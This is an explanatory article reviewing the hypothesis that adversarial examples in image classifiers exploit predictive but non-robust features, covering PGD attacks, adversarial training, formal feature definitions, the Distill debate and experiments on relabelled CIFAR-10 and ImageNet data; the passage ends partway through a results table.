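# Adversarial examples as non-robust but predictive features

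## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have debated why such small changes work since the effect was first reported in 2013. For some years, the usual explanations treated it as a defect resulting from too little training data or the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that images contain faint patterns that predict what the image shows, that models use these patterns although people do not, and that these alterations work by changing them.

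### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original photograph to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, and it classified the picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered every colour value in the picture, whichever would increase the network's error, by the same tiny amount, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified the second as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

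Results on adversarial examples mean little without a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon, and researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value a little. The L2 norm is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few pixels. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where each image is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Common budgets there are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.009, or a little over 2/255, so it is the tighter of the two for changes that cover the whole image.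 Both norms only roughly approximate whether a person would notice the change.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In each step, the attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel value would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the values slightly to raise the error on the true label (or lower it on a chosen wrong label). If the total change exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces the image with the nearest one within the budget, which is the projection. The attacker then repeats the process from the new image. The panda attack is roughly PGD with a single step.

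PGD can also be used in training. Standard training adjusts a network to reduce its average error on unmodified images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out a form of adversarial training that first runs the attack on the current network, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the attacked images, with their true labels. These two steps repeat, with the attack maximising the error and the training minimising that maximum.

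Two figures describe the outcome. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when someone attacks them within a stated budget. Ilyas and colleagues reported both for CIFAR-10, with L2 budgets:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
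| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by four to five percentage points and raised robust accuracy at the larger perturbation budget from 0% to about 71%.

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than standard accuracy because an image counts only if *no* allowed change fools the network, and nobody can try every change. Any measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and it depends on the attack used. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Researchers now usually report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used it in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential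 misalignment* and found that a standard network scored 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% on attacked ones. They regard the problem as unsolved because even the most robust networks still fall well short of human vision.

### What the hypothesis says

Ilyas and colleagues released their paper in May 2019 and published it that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Their argument starts from the fact that standard training rewards only accuracy. It does not favour ears or a tail over any other signal that predicts "cat" equally well. If the data contain predictive signals that people overlook, a classifier will probably pick those up too.

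*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) calls any function of the input that correlates with the true label a useful feature. A robust feature still correlates with the label after the worst change the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an allowed change can remove or reverse its correlation with the label. The shape of a cat's ear would be a reasonable example of a robust feature, since no change within the budget can remove an ear from a photograph. Non-robust features are harder to exemplify because they tend to look like noise when researchers isolate them, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out. On this account, the network has learned that a certain faint pattern goes with gibbons, which is true in its data, and the attacker adds that pattern to a picture of a panda. The attack requires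 no flaw in the network. The 2019 paper therefore describes vulnerability as "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features".

"Useful" here means useful on a particular distribution of data. A pattern can predict labels very well across one collection of photographs, including its test images, and stop predicting them when the camera or setting changes. This qualification has become more important since 2019. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the prevailing view is that non-robust features are "spurious shortcuts".

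None of the older explanations requires an attack to alter real information about the class. One explanation was overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its finite training set and an attacker exploits them. Another was high dimension. For certain data distributions, any boundary between classes provably passes close to a large fraction of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear function multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so if an attacker shifts all *n* inputs by epsilon, each in the harmful direction, the output moves by epsilon × *n* × the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs (a typical ImageNet picture), an epsilon of 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the output moves by more than 10, though no single input has changed visibly. They compared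 networks to a Potemkin village, a façade, because networks work on natural images but fail on other inputs.

If adversarial examples come from defects, engineers can hope to fix the defects and keep the accuracy, perhaps with more data or with regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data). Goodfellow and colleagues had already found some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, since generic remedies such as dropout, pretraining and averaging several models did not significantly reduce the vulnerability. If adversarial examples instead come from features that help classification, removing the vulnerability means giving up some predictive signal, so accuracy should fall, at least on data like the training data. The table above is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because adversarial training could lower accuracy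 for other reasons.

Ilyas and colleagues also addressed the rival theories. They argued that high dimension cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because people do train reasonably robust classifiers on the same images. They said linearity cannot fully explain them either, because less linear classifiers are not more robust. They were more receptive to Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robust learning needs more data, because adversarial training discards the non-robust features, which leaves less usable information in each image, so the network needs more images.

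The high-dimension view has since returned in a form that largely avoids their objection. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of the class. A "cat" region that large comes close to every photograph of a dog. Its dimension depends on the network and not just on image space, and across 18 networks a lower dimension was associated with higher robust accuracy. This is good evidence about how near adversarial examples are, but it does not settle whether the small change that turns a dog into a "cat" uses patterns that predict cats, as the 2019 hypothesis proposes. The two accounts could both be true.

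### Two possible worlds

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues' *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which collects six comments on the paper with replies from its authors. The commenters who re-ran the experiments, including two who were sceptical at first, reproduced the results.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the same six people who wrote the original paper, explain what is at stake most clearly in their replies, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They describe two possible worlds. In World 1, the model has bugs: moving an image in certain directions changes the output, even though those directions don't help predict the class of natural images. In World 2, the model relies on directions that do predict the class, and an attack reverses them.

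The two look identical from outside, since in both a tiny change flips the answer. Training a new model only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the class that the attack aimed at, distinguishes them. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a simplified example, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a network that separates cats from dogs puts a weight of 100 on some faint pattern *f*, where a positive score means "cat".

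In World 1, *f* averages zero for both cats and dogs, and the model's weight on *f* is an accident of training. An attacker who raises *f* by 0.05 in a photograph of a dog adds 5 points to the cat score, which makes the model classify the dog as a cat. A new model trained on many such images, each labelled with the attacker's target class, learns that positive *f* means cat. But *f* carries no information in ordinary photographs, so the new model does no better than guessing on them.

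In World 2, *f* averages +0.02 on cats and −0.02 on dogs. On ordinary photographs it contributes 2 points in the right direction, which is why the network uses it. The same attack raises *f* on a typical dog from −0.02 to +0.03, which changes its contribution from −2 to +3. A fresh model trained on the attacked images again learns that positive *f* means cat, but this time the rule is correct, on average, for real cats. The new model should classify unaltered test images better than chance, even though most of its training labels would look wrong to a person.

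When Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment, the new models classified ordinary test images far better than chance. They concluded that World 1 alone cannot explain adversarial vulnerability, but they did not rule out that some adversarial examples belong to it. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, one of the six Distill comments, Nakkiran (2019) argued that both worlds are real at once. This is possible because the labels describe directions, or individual perturbations, and one network can have some of each kind.

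### Four claims, and the two that the authors disown

The claim that adversarial examples "are features" may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that useful non-robust features exist, that standard models rely on them, that attacks exploit them, or that they account for all adversarial examples.

Whether non-robust but predictive features exist depends on the data and on the limit set on the size of perturbations. They could exist in photographs but not in some other kind of image, so reports from new fields, such as the 2026 work on biomedical images, add some evidence.

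The existence of well-generalising non-robust features in the data does not show that a given model relies on them. Engstrom and colleagues make this point to correct an over-reading of their paper, noting that a model may never learn such features and that perhaps only certain architectures can. They therefore deny having claimed that adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset. They say the dataset plays *a* role, since they could make ordinary training produce fairly robust models by changing the training images alone. One referee in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019) had raised the same issue, asking whether some training frameworks might be prone to produce non-robust features, and called it a chicken-and-egg problem.

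The hypothesis makes the further claim that attacks exploit these features. A network might rely on non-robust features while PGD fools it in some other way. Because the claim depends on the attack, Engstrom and colleagues say that adversarial examples can flip useful features, and that they do so when the attacker generates them by standard methods.

The authors do not claim that non-robust features account for *all* adversarial examples, though the original paper's title seems to say so. A footnote in the paper allows that vulnerability may also arise from other causes, and the authors' replies list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the things they never meant to say. Nakkiran reports that many readers had taken them to be saying it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) singles out adversarial samples that use no non-robust features as cases the theory does not address.

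The hypothesis is weaker without that last claim, but most of its practical implications still hold. If a fair share of adversarial examples work by reversing features that models use because they are predictive, repairing every bug in a network would still leave it open to attack. The 2019 paper does not give the size of that share.

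## Mathematical definitions of robust and non-robust features

Whether an attack exploits non-robust features depends on how those features are defined. Ilyas and colleagues gave a formal definition, and most later work adopts or adapts it. It worked well for predicting the results of their own experiments, but it is too broad because it also covers cases that belong to World 1, where the attack changes nothing that predicts the label.

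### The 2019 definitions

The definitions assume two classes, so each image *x*, a list of pixel values, has a label *y* of +1 or −1 (cat or dog, for instance). Image-label pairs are drawn from a distribution D, the population behind both the training and the test set. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a single number, such as its average brightness or how furry its subject looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

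A feature is ρ-useful (ρ is the Greek letter rho), for some ρ above zero, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over D. The product is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means the two usually agree. If the classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label, and it can't exceed 1.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful (γ is gamma), for some γ above zero, if

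E[inf over δ in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is a change to the image, and Δ(*x*) is the set of changes that the budget allows. The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that any of those changes can produce, so the attacker picks the most damaging change for each image separately, before the results are averaged. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Under attack, it points to the wrong class on average.

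A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts the sign of the total. Standard training rewards agreement between the total and the label, and adversarial training rewards that agreement after the worst allowed change to the input. The definition of a robust feature is slightly different because it is based on the worst change for each feature separately. An attacker has to choose one change for the whole sum, so a set of features may be harder to reverse together than one at a time.

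### Ten thousand weak signals

The framework builds on an earlier one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described an artificial dataset on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a random label *y*, one strong coordinate that equals *y* with probability *p* (for example, 95%), and *d* weak coordinates. Each weak coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is small.

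Suppose there are 10,000 weak coordinates and η is 0.03. The sign of each one matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Their average also has mean 0.03*y*, but averaging 10,000 independent values divides the standard deviation by 100, to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the strong coordinate.

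Suppose an attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label, a small change compared with each coordinate's standard deviation of 1. The mean of the average moves from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, while its standard deviation stays at 0.01, so its sign matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. The strong coordinate, which is always near +1 or −1, still gives the right answer 95% of the time.

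Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this problem on their dataset. If a classifier errs on a share *e* of unaltered examples, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most *e* × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 19*e* when *p* is 95%. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. This is because an attacker can reverse the weak coordinates of an example whose strong coordinate is right, making it statistically identical to an unaltered example of the other class whose strong coordinate is wrong. Such unaltered examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of the data must classify at least four-fifths of them correctly. It then misclassifies at least four-fifths of the attacked examples. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

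A second theorem describes the classifiers that training produces. With η at least 4/√*d*, a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) reaches more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained version uses the strong coordinate, and its standard and robust accuracy are both *p* for any perturbation budget below 1. A similar pattern appeared on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the standard linear classifier gave some weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. With limited training data, noise could also produce brittle features of this kind.

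Researchers disagree about how far the model applies to real images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some merit, because after a shift of 2η the weak coordinates have exactly the other class's distribution, so even an observer who knew the whole distribution would usually change their answer. A slightly altered photograph of a dog keeps its label because people still see a dog in it, whereas the label in the artificial dataset stays the same only because the model's designers stipulate that it does.

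*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. It found that images from different classes that lie very close together are too rare to appear in benchmark test sets, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on those sets. This is evidence against the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy, but the features hypothesis does not depend on that claim. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that models might rely on non-robust features even where a perfect, robust classifier exists. Ilyas and colleagues gave a two-dimensional example of this, in which standard training finds an accurate but fragile boundary and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

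### Goh's linear features

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, one of the Distill comments, asked what non-robust features look like in the simplest case, where a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values:

*f*(*x*) = *a*ᵀ*x* / sd(*a*)

The list *a* holds one weight per pixel, and *a*ᵀ*x* multiplies each pixel value by its weight and adds up the results. The divisor sd(*a*) is the standard deviation of that sum over the data, which gives the feature unit variance. (Goh writes it as the Σ-norm of *a*, the square root of *a*ᵀΣ*a*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels and every pixel has mean zero.)

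Because *f* is linear, *f*(*x* + δ) equals *f*(*x*) + *f*(δ). An attack therefore adds *y* · *a*ᵀδ / sd(*a*) to the product *y* · *f*(*x*), whatever the image. If the budget allows a change δ it also allows −δ, so the attacker can do equal damage to either class, and *y* drops out. The most damage comes from making *a*ᵀδ as negative as possible. For a change of size 1, the largest value that *a*ᵀδ can take is called the dual norm of *a*, here dual(*a*), and for a change of size ε it is ε times that. Hence

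robust usefulness = E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] − ε · dual(*a*) / sd(*a*)

The first term is the feature's usefulness and the second is what the attack takes away. With an L2 budget, the dual norm is the L2 norm of the weights. With an L-infinity budget, it is the sum of their absolute values, since the attacker can move every pixel by the full amount. Applied to the 10,000 weak signals, with an L-infinity budget of 0.06, the formula gives:

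| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak coordinate | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak coordinates | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Pooling the weak signals makes them about 32 times as useful but no harder to reverse, because the same perturbation budget of 0.03 is enough to cancel one signal or all of them.

Goh applied the formula to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10, with the singular vectors of the data (its main independent patterns of variation) as features. Under an L2 budget, the finer patterns were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and none stood out as both useful and fragile. Goh therefore used two methods to construct features that were useful but fragile.

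Goh's first method takes every pattern below a certain level of robustness, gives each a plus or minus sign so that it points towards the right class, and adds them up. The sum is useful and non-robust for the same reason as the average of the weak coordinates, and Goh considers it the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The second is to mix a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. For example, one coordinate might have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and another might have standard deviation 0.01 and no correlation with the label. Multiplying the second by 100 gives it standard deviation 1 as well, and dividing the sum of the two by √2 restores unit variance. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. An L2 budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move the second coordinate by ten of its standard deviations, which reduces the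 usefulness by 10/√2, or about 7.1. The robust usefulness is therefore about −6.4.

By the 2019 definition, this mixture is a useful, non-robust feature, even though all of its predictive power comes from the first coordinate and nearly all of its fragility comes from the second. An attack on it changes almost nothing that predicts the label. The fragility is therefore a bug in the weights, which is World 1, but it counts as World 2 under the definition.

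Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their paper, but they and Goh agree that such mixtures could not have produced the shifted-label result. In that experiment, networks trained on attacked images labeled with the attack's target class learned to classify ordinary images. With a mixture, the attack would have flipped only the useless part and left the robust part paired with the wrong label. Goh described finding a succinct definition that separates the two kinds as an open problem.

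### Whether every dataset qualifies

Nakkiran objected more broadly that the definition is vacuous. He argued that every distribution has non-robust features in this sense, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all of the data. Finding non-robust features in CIFAR-10 therefore reveals nothing about CIFAR-10.

Such a twin is easy to construct. Suppose a dataset contains only images that are all black or all white apart from noise of at most 0.1 per pixel, similar to a toy dataset that Nakkiran uses. Average brightness is then a very robust feature. A second function equals average brightness, but with the sign reversed when the top-left pixel is more than 0.1 from both pure black and pure white. No image in the dataset meets this condition, so the two functions agree on every image and are equally useful. But an attacker can always meet it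 by changing that pixel by slightly more than 0.1, so the second function is non-robust.

The definition allows this because a feature can be any function, including ones that no training procedure would find. One could restrict it to functions that some family of classifiers can learn, but then the answer would depend on the family. Nakkiran wanted an intrinsic definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, but knew of no satisfactory one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) had made some progress toward one. It looks for robust functions of the data without using the labels, requiring only that the functions vary across the dataset. Any limit on how robust such functions can be therefore also limits the robustness of every classifier. These functions are not guaranteed to predict labels, although in the paper's experiments they carried enough information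 for accurate models.

Engstrom and colleagues did not address vacuity in their reply to Nakkiran, but their answer to Goh partly covers it. They wrote that they had designed the framework to describe and predict their experiments, and that the experiments establish more than the framework states. This is a fair defence, because one network learned something true about ordinary images from another network's attacks, and it would not have learned that from an artificial function like the black-and-white example. But it means that the evidence for the hypothesis comes from the experiments, not from the existence of features that satisfy the formula.

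### Two metrics in a Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also proved results for a case with two classes, which are Gaussian clouds (multi-dimensional bell curves) of the same shape, centred on μ and −μ. The learner estimates μ and the covariance matrix, which describes how far the data spread in each direction, by choosing the values that make the data most probable (maximum likelihood). It then assigns each new point to the more likely class.

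This learner uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. A step of 0.1 is therefore large in directions where the data barely vary and small where they vary a lot. The attacker's budget uses the ordinary L2 distance, which counts a step of 0.1 the same in every direction. Ilyas and colleagues identify non-robust features with the mismatch between these two distances.

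Their first theorem puts a number on it. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a penalty of *C* times the squared L2 length of the change. (The theorem as printed has the plain length, but the proof works with the square.) Take as the loss the squared Mahalanobis distance from a point to the centre of its class, which is twice the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant. In a direction where the data have variance *v*, the best attack stretches the point's distance from the centre by a factor of *Cv*/(*Cv* − 1), provided that *C* is greater than 1/*v*. Before the attack each direction contributes 1 to the average loss, so the attack adds

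the sum over directions of [*Cv*/(*Cv* − 1)]² − 1

With two directions and *C* = 4, variances of (1, 1) give an added loss of 2 × (4/3)² − 2 ≈ 1.56. Variances of (1.5, 0.5) have the same total but give 1.2² + 2² − 2 = 3.44, mostly from the direction where the data vary less. For a given total variance, the added loss is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the two measures of distance agree up to scale.

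The formula does not contain μ, so it is the same whether or not the narrow direction separates the classes. It captures fragility but not usefulness. Usefulness affects the weight that the classifier gives each direction. If the directions vary independently, this weight is determined by the distance between the class centres along the direction, divided by the variance. A narrow direction that separates the classes therefore gets a large weight and is easy to attack.

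The second theorem describes adversarial training, for small budgets. The learner still finds the true centres but overestimates the variances. Where the true variance is *v*, it learns

*v*/2 + 1/λ + √(*v*/λ + *v*²/4)

where λ (lambda) falls as the budget grows. With a tiny budget λ is huge and the learned variance is just *v*. As the budget grows, the learned covariance looks more and more like the attacker's metric, which treats all directions alike. With λ = 4, variances of 1.5 and 0.5 become about 1.97 and 0.93, and the ratio between them falls from 3 to 2.1. The classifier therefore relies less on the narrow direction, even if that direction is useful. Strictly, the formula solves a version of the problem in which the budget limits the average squared length of the changes, which becomes equivalent to the original as the number of dimensions grows.

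A third theorem follows from this and concerns the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Tsipras and colleagues had observed that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. The theorem shows that, in the Gaussian model, the largest possible angle between the gradient and the line between the class centres is smaller for the robust classifier. In the example above, it falls from 30° to about 21°.

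A later paper, *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training*, relaxes the assumptions by replacing the Gaussians with more general symmetric distributions. It treats training as a game between attacker and learner. At any equilibrium, the classifier gives non-robust features no weight. But the usual procedure, in which the two sides take turns responding to each other's latest move, may never converge to an equilibrium.

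*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker's metric take other shapes, so that the attacker can perturb inputs further in some directions than in others. It also divides the coordinates into blocks that differ in usefulness and robustness. Defending some directions reduced accuracy, while defending others did not. If that carries over to images, the label "non-robust" is too coarse to predict how much accuracy a robust model will lose.

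### Definitions since 2019

Later authors have tried to narrow down which functions count as features. The most developed attempt uses kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are. An extremely wide network, trained in very small steps, makes its predictions by comparing a new image with every training image under a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Two images are similar under this kernel if a small change to the network's weights tends to move the network's outputs for both images in the same direction. The kernel depends on the network's architecture and can be calculated before training.

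Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split such a network's prediction into a sum of features. They put the similarity of every pair of training images into a square table and calculate its eigenvectors *u*ᵢ and eigenvalues *s*ᵢ, which break the table down into independent patterns of similarity, from strongest to weakest. Feature number *i* is then

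*f*ᵢ(*x*) = (1/*s*ᵢ) · (*k*(*x*)ᵀ*u*ᵢ) · (*u*ᵢᵀ*Y*)

where *k*(*x*) lists the similarity of *x* to each training image and *Y* lists the training labels. There is one feature per training image, and together they add up to the full prediction. This removes artificial twins, because the architecture and the data fix the list of features. It does not give Nakkiran the intrinsic definition he wanted, since another architecture has another list, though in practice the top features looked much alike across seven kernels.

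They also score features by accuracy instead of correlation, mainly so that the definitions extend to more than two classes. A feature is useful if its accuracy is better than always guessing the most common class, and non-robust if an attack brings that accuracy to about zero. This makes the condition for "non-robust" harder to satisfy. For example, a feature whose sign is right on 10% of images under attack would count as robust here, but its sign is a non-robust feature under the 2019 definition.

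Tsilivis and Kempe studied images of cars and planes from CIFAR-10 and found that many of the first 100 features were useful but non-robust. These features looked random to people. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust; one seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Wide networks learn the features with the largest eigenvalues first, which would explain why robustness declines during training. But keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

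This is direct evidence that networks in the fixed-kernel regime use both robust and non-robust features, but networks in practical use tend to leave that regime during training. The robustness scores also come from a one-step attack, so some of the features scored as robust might fail against a stronger one. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) finds kernel classifiers more robust than standard neural networks and comparable to adversarially trained ones, so conclusions about fragility in one family may not carry over to the other.

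*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) instead measures the attacker's perturbations in the kernel's feature space. The attacker and the learner then share a metric, so the worst-case training loss has an exact formula. With a suitable perturbation budget, that loss is an upper bound on the loss from ordinary attacks on the input.

Other recent papers keep the 2019 vocabulary and change what it requires:

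- *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) asks a robust feature to be predictive and also to stay nearly constant under attack. The 2019 version lets it move a long way, provided that it still predicts the label.
- *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) defines robustness against corruptions such as fog and blur, and leaves the effect on predictions out of the definition.
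- *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls a feature non-robust if an attack changes its value substantially.
- *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* defines usefulness separately for each class, and only for features that a given network has learned.

Counts of non-robust features under these different definitions are therefore not comparable. The basic problem of telling which features are both useful and non-robust also remains unsolved, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) lists it as the key question.

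In all the versions that include usefulness, usefulness is an average, so a feature that predicts the label across a dataset can point to the wrong label on a particular image. *Natural Jammers* looks for such images by comparing a standard and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. With one common architecture, both networks were right on 66% of them and neither on 20%. Only the standard network was right on 10%, and only the adversarially trained one on 4.3%. Non-robust features may have misled the standard network on that last group. Blurring away fine detail let it classify up to 31.8% of the group correctly, which fits this explanation. However, the group contains only images that the standard network had got wrong, so almost any change to them would have corrected some.

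*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* most directly addresses the confusion between features and bugs. It limits the 2019 definition to "data features", which correlate with the data distribution itself, and proposes a test for whether a given attack has altered any. The test uses four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. It scores the attack by how much their average prediction shifts, relative to the shift from replacing the image with a real one from the target class. A score near 1 means the attack has altered data features, and a score near 0 means it has exploited a bug in one network. The test would detect Goh's mixture as long as the other networks had not learned the same useless coordinate. It assumes that separately trained networks learn much the same features, and its designers expect it to fail for architectures and datasets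 where results vary a lot between training runs.

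## Training on images relabelled to match their adversarial target

The main evidence for the features hypothesis is an experiment that distinguishes World 1 from World 2 by training a new network only on adversarial examples labelled with the attack's target class. The experiment has two versions, one with random targets and one with a fixed target for each original class.

### From a dog to a "cat"

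Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. They then used it to alter every image in the training set. Suppose one image shows a dog, and its target, drawn at random from the ten classes, is "cat". Each PGD step moves the image a distance of 0.1 (in the L2 norm) in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in "cat". The total change is limited to 0.5, which five steps are enough to reach. The attack runs for 100 steps, using the rest to find more effective changes of the same size. At the end, the network classifies the picture as a cat, while a person still sees the same dog.

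The altered picture goes into a new training set with the label "cat". After doing this for all the images, Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network on the new set from scratch, using standard training. They tested it on unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images with their true labels. Random guessing would get 10% of them right.

Each image's new label is drawn from all ten classes with equal probability, including the image's own class, so about one image in ten keeps its correct label. Dogs get each of the ten labels equally often, so an image's visible content is unrelated to its label. If the draw left out the image's own class, dogs would get every label except "dog", and a network that learned from visible content would do worse than chance at predicting correct labels.

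They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They used a larger L2 budget of 3 because these images have many more pixels.

### Why shifted labels make a harder test

In the shifted-label dataset, the target is always the next class in a fixed order. On CIFAR-10, dogs are relabelled "frog", birds are relabelled "cat", and trucks, the last class, are relabelled "plane", the first class.

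The visible content now predicts the label perfectly, so a network can fit every training image by learning rules such as calling dogs "frog", but it would then get every ordinary test image wrong. To do well on the test, it has to learn from the faint frog pattern that the attack added to each dog, even though the dog's shape fits the training labels just as well.

In the terms of the 2019 definitions, Ilyas and colleagues wanted the two datasets to have roughly these correlations:

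| Feature, as it behaves in ordinary images | Correlation with the random label | Correlation with the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and non-robust | Positive | Positive |
| Useful and robust | About zero | Negative |

The attack may also add useless patterns that exploit bugs in the first network, but, as in World 1, these can't help the second network on the test set.

The zero in the table is only approximate. An attack that pushes a dog image towards "cat" may add a trace of a robust cat feature, and in the randomly relabelled dataset nothing outweighs that trace. In the shifted-label dataset, the dog's robust features are much stronger than the trace and are paired with the wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for building the second dataset.

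### Accuracy on ordinary images

The second networks did far better than chance on both datasets:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Randomly relabelled dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted-label result on CIFAR-10 is the most informative of these. Accuracy was more than four times the chance rate, even though the visible content of every training image was paired with the wrong class label.

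The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the classes are very unequal in size. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories that make up the nine classes. If the test set has the same number of images from each category, as ImageNet's does, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. The networks had no obvious reason to adopt that answer, because the most common label in the shifted-label dataset is the one that comes after "dog", and always giving that label would be right about a tenth of the time at best. But a score of 64.4% could still come mostly from recognising dogs, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on the other eight classes.

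None of these figures measures how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features. A score of 63.3% doesn't mean that such features supply two-thirds of the original network's accuracy, since robust and non-robust features can provide overlapping information. The second network may also miss some useful non-robust features. As *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* points out, the perturbations may not contain enough variety of them, and the altered images differ somewhat from the test images.

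### Controls

The effect depends heavily on which network supplies the perturbations. To check whether the many attack steps and new labels could produce it with any network, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in place of the standard one. Small perturbations rarely change that network's prediction, so they should add few non-robust features of the target class. Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones. The 25.2% is still well above chance, which is a reason to take leakage of robust features seriously in the random version.

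Another control asks what the networks trained on shifted labels had learned instead when they got an image wrong. Ilyas and colleagues shifted the labels of the test set in the same way, so that the "correct" answer for a dog became "frog", and scored the same networks again:

| Network that made the perturbations | Accuracy with true test labels | Accuracy with shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|
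| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
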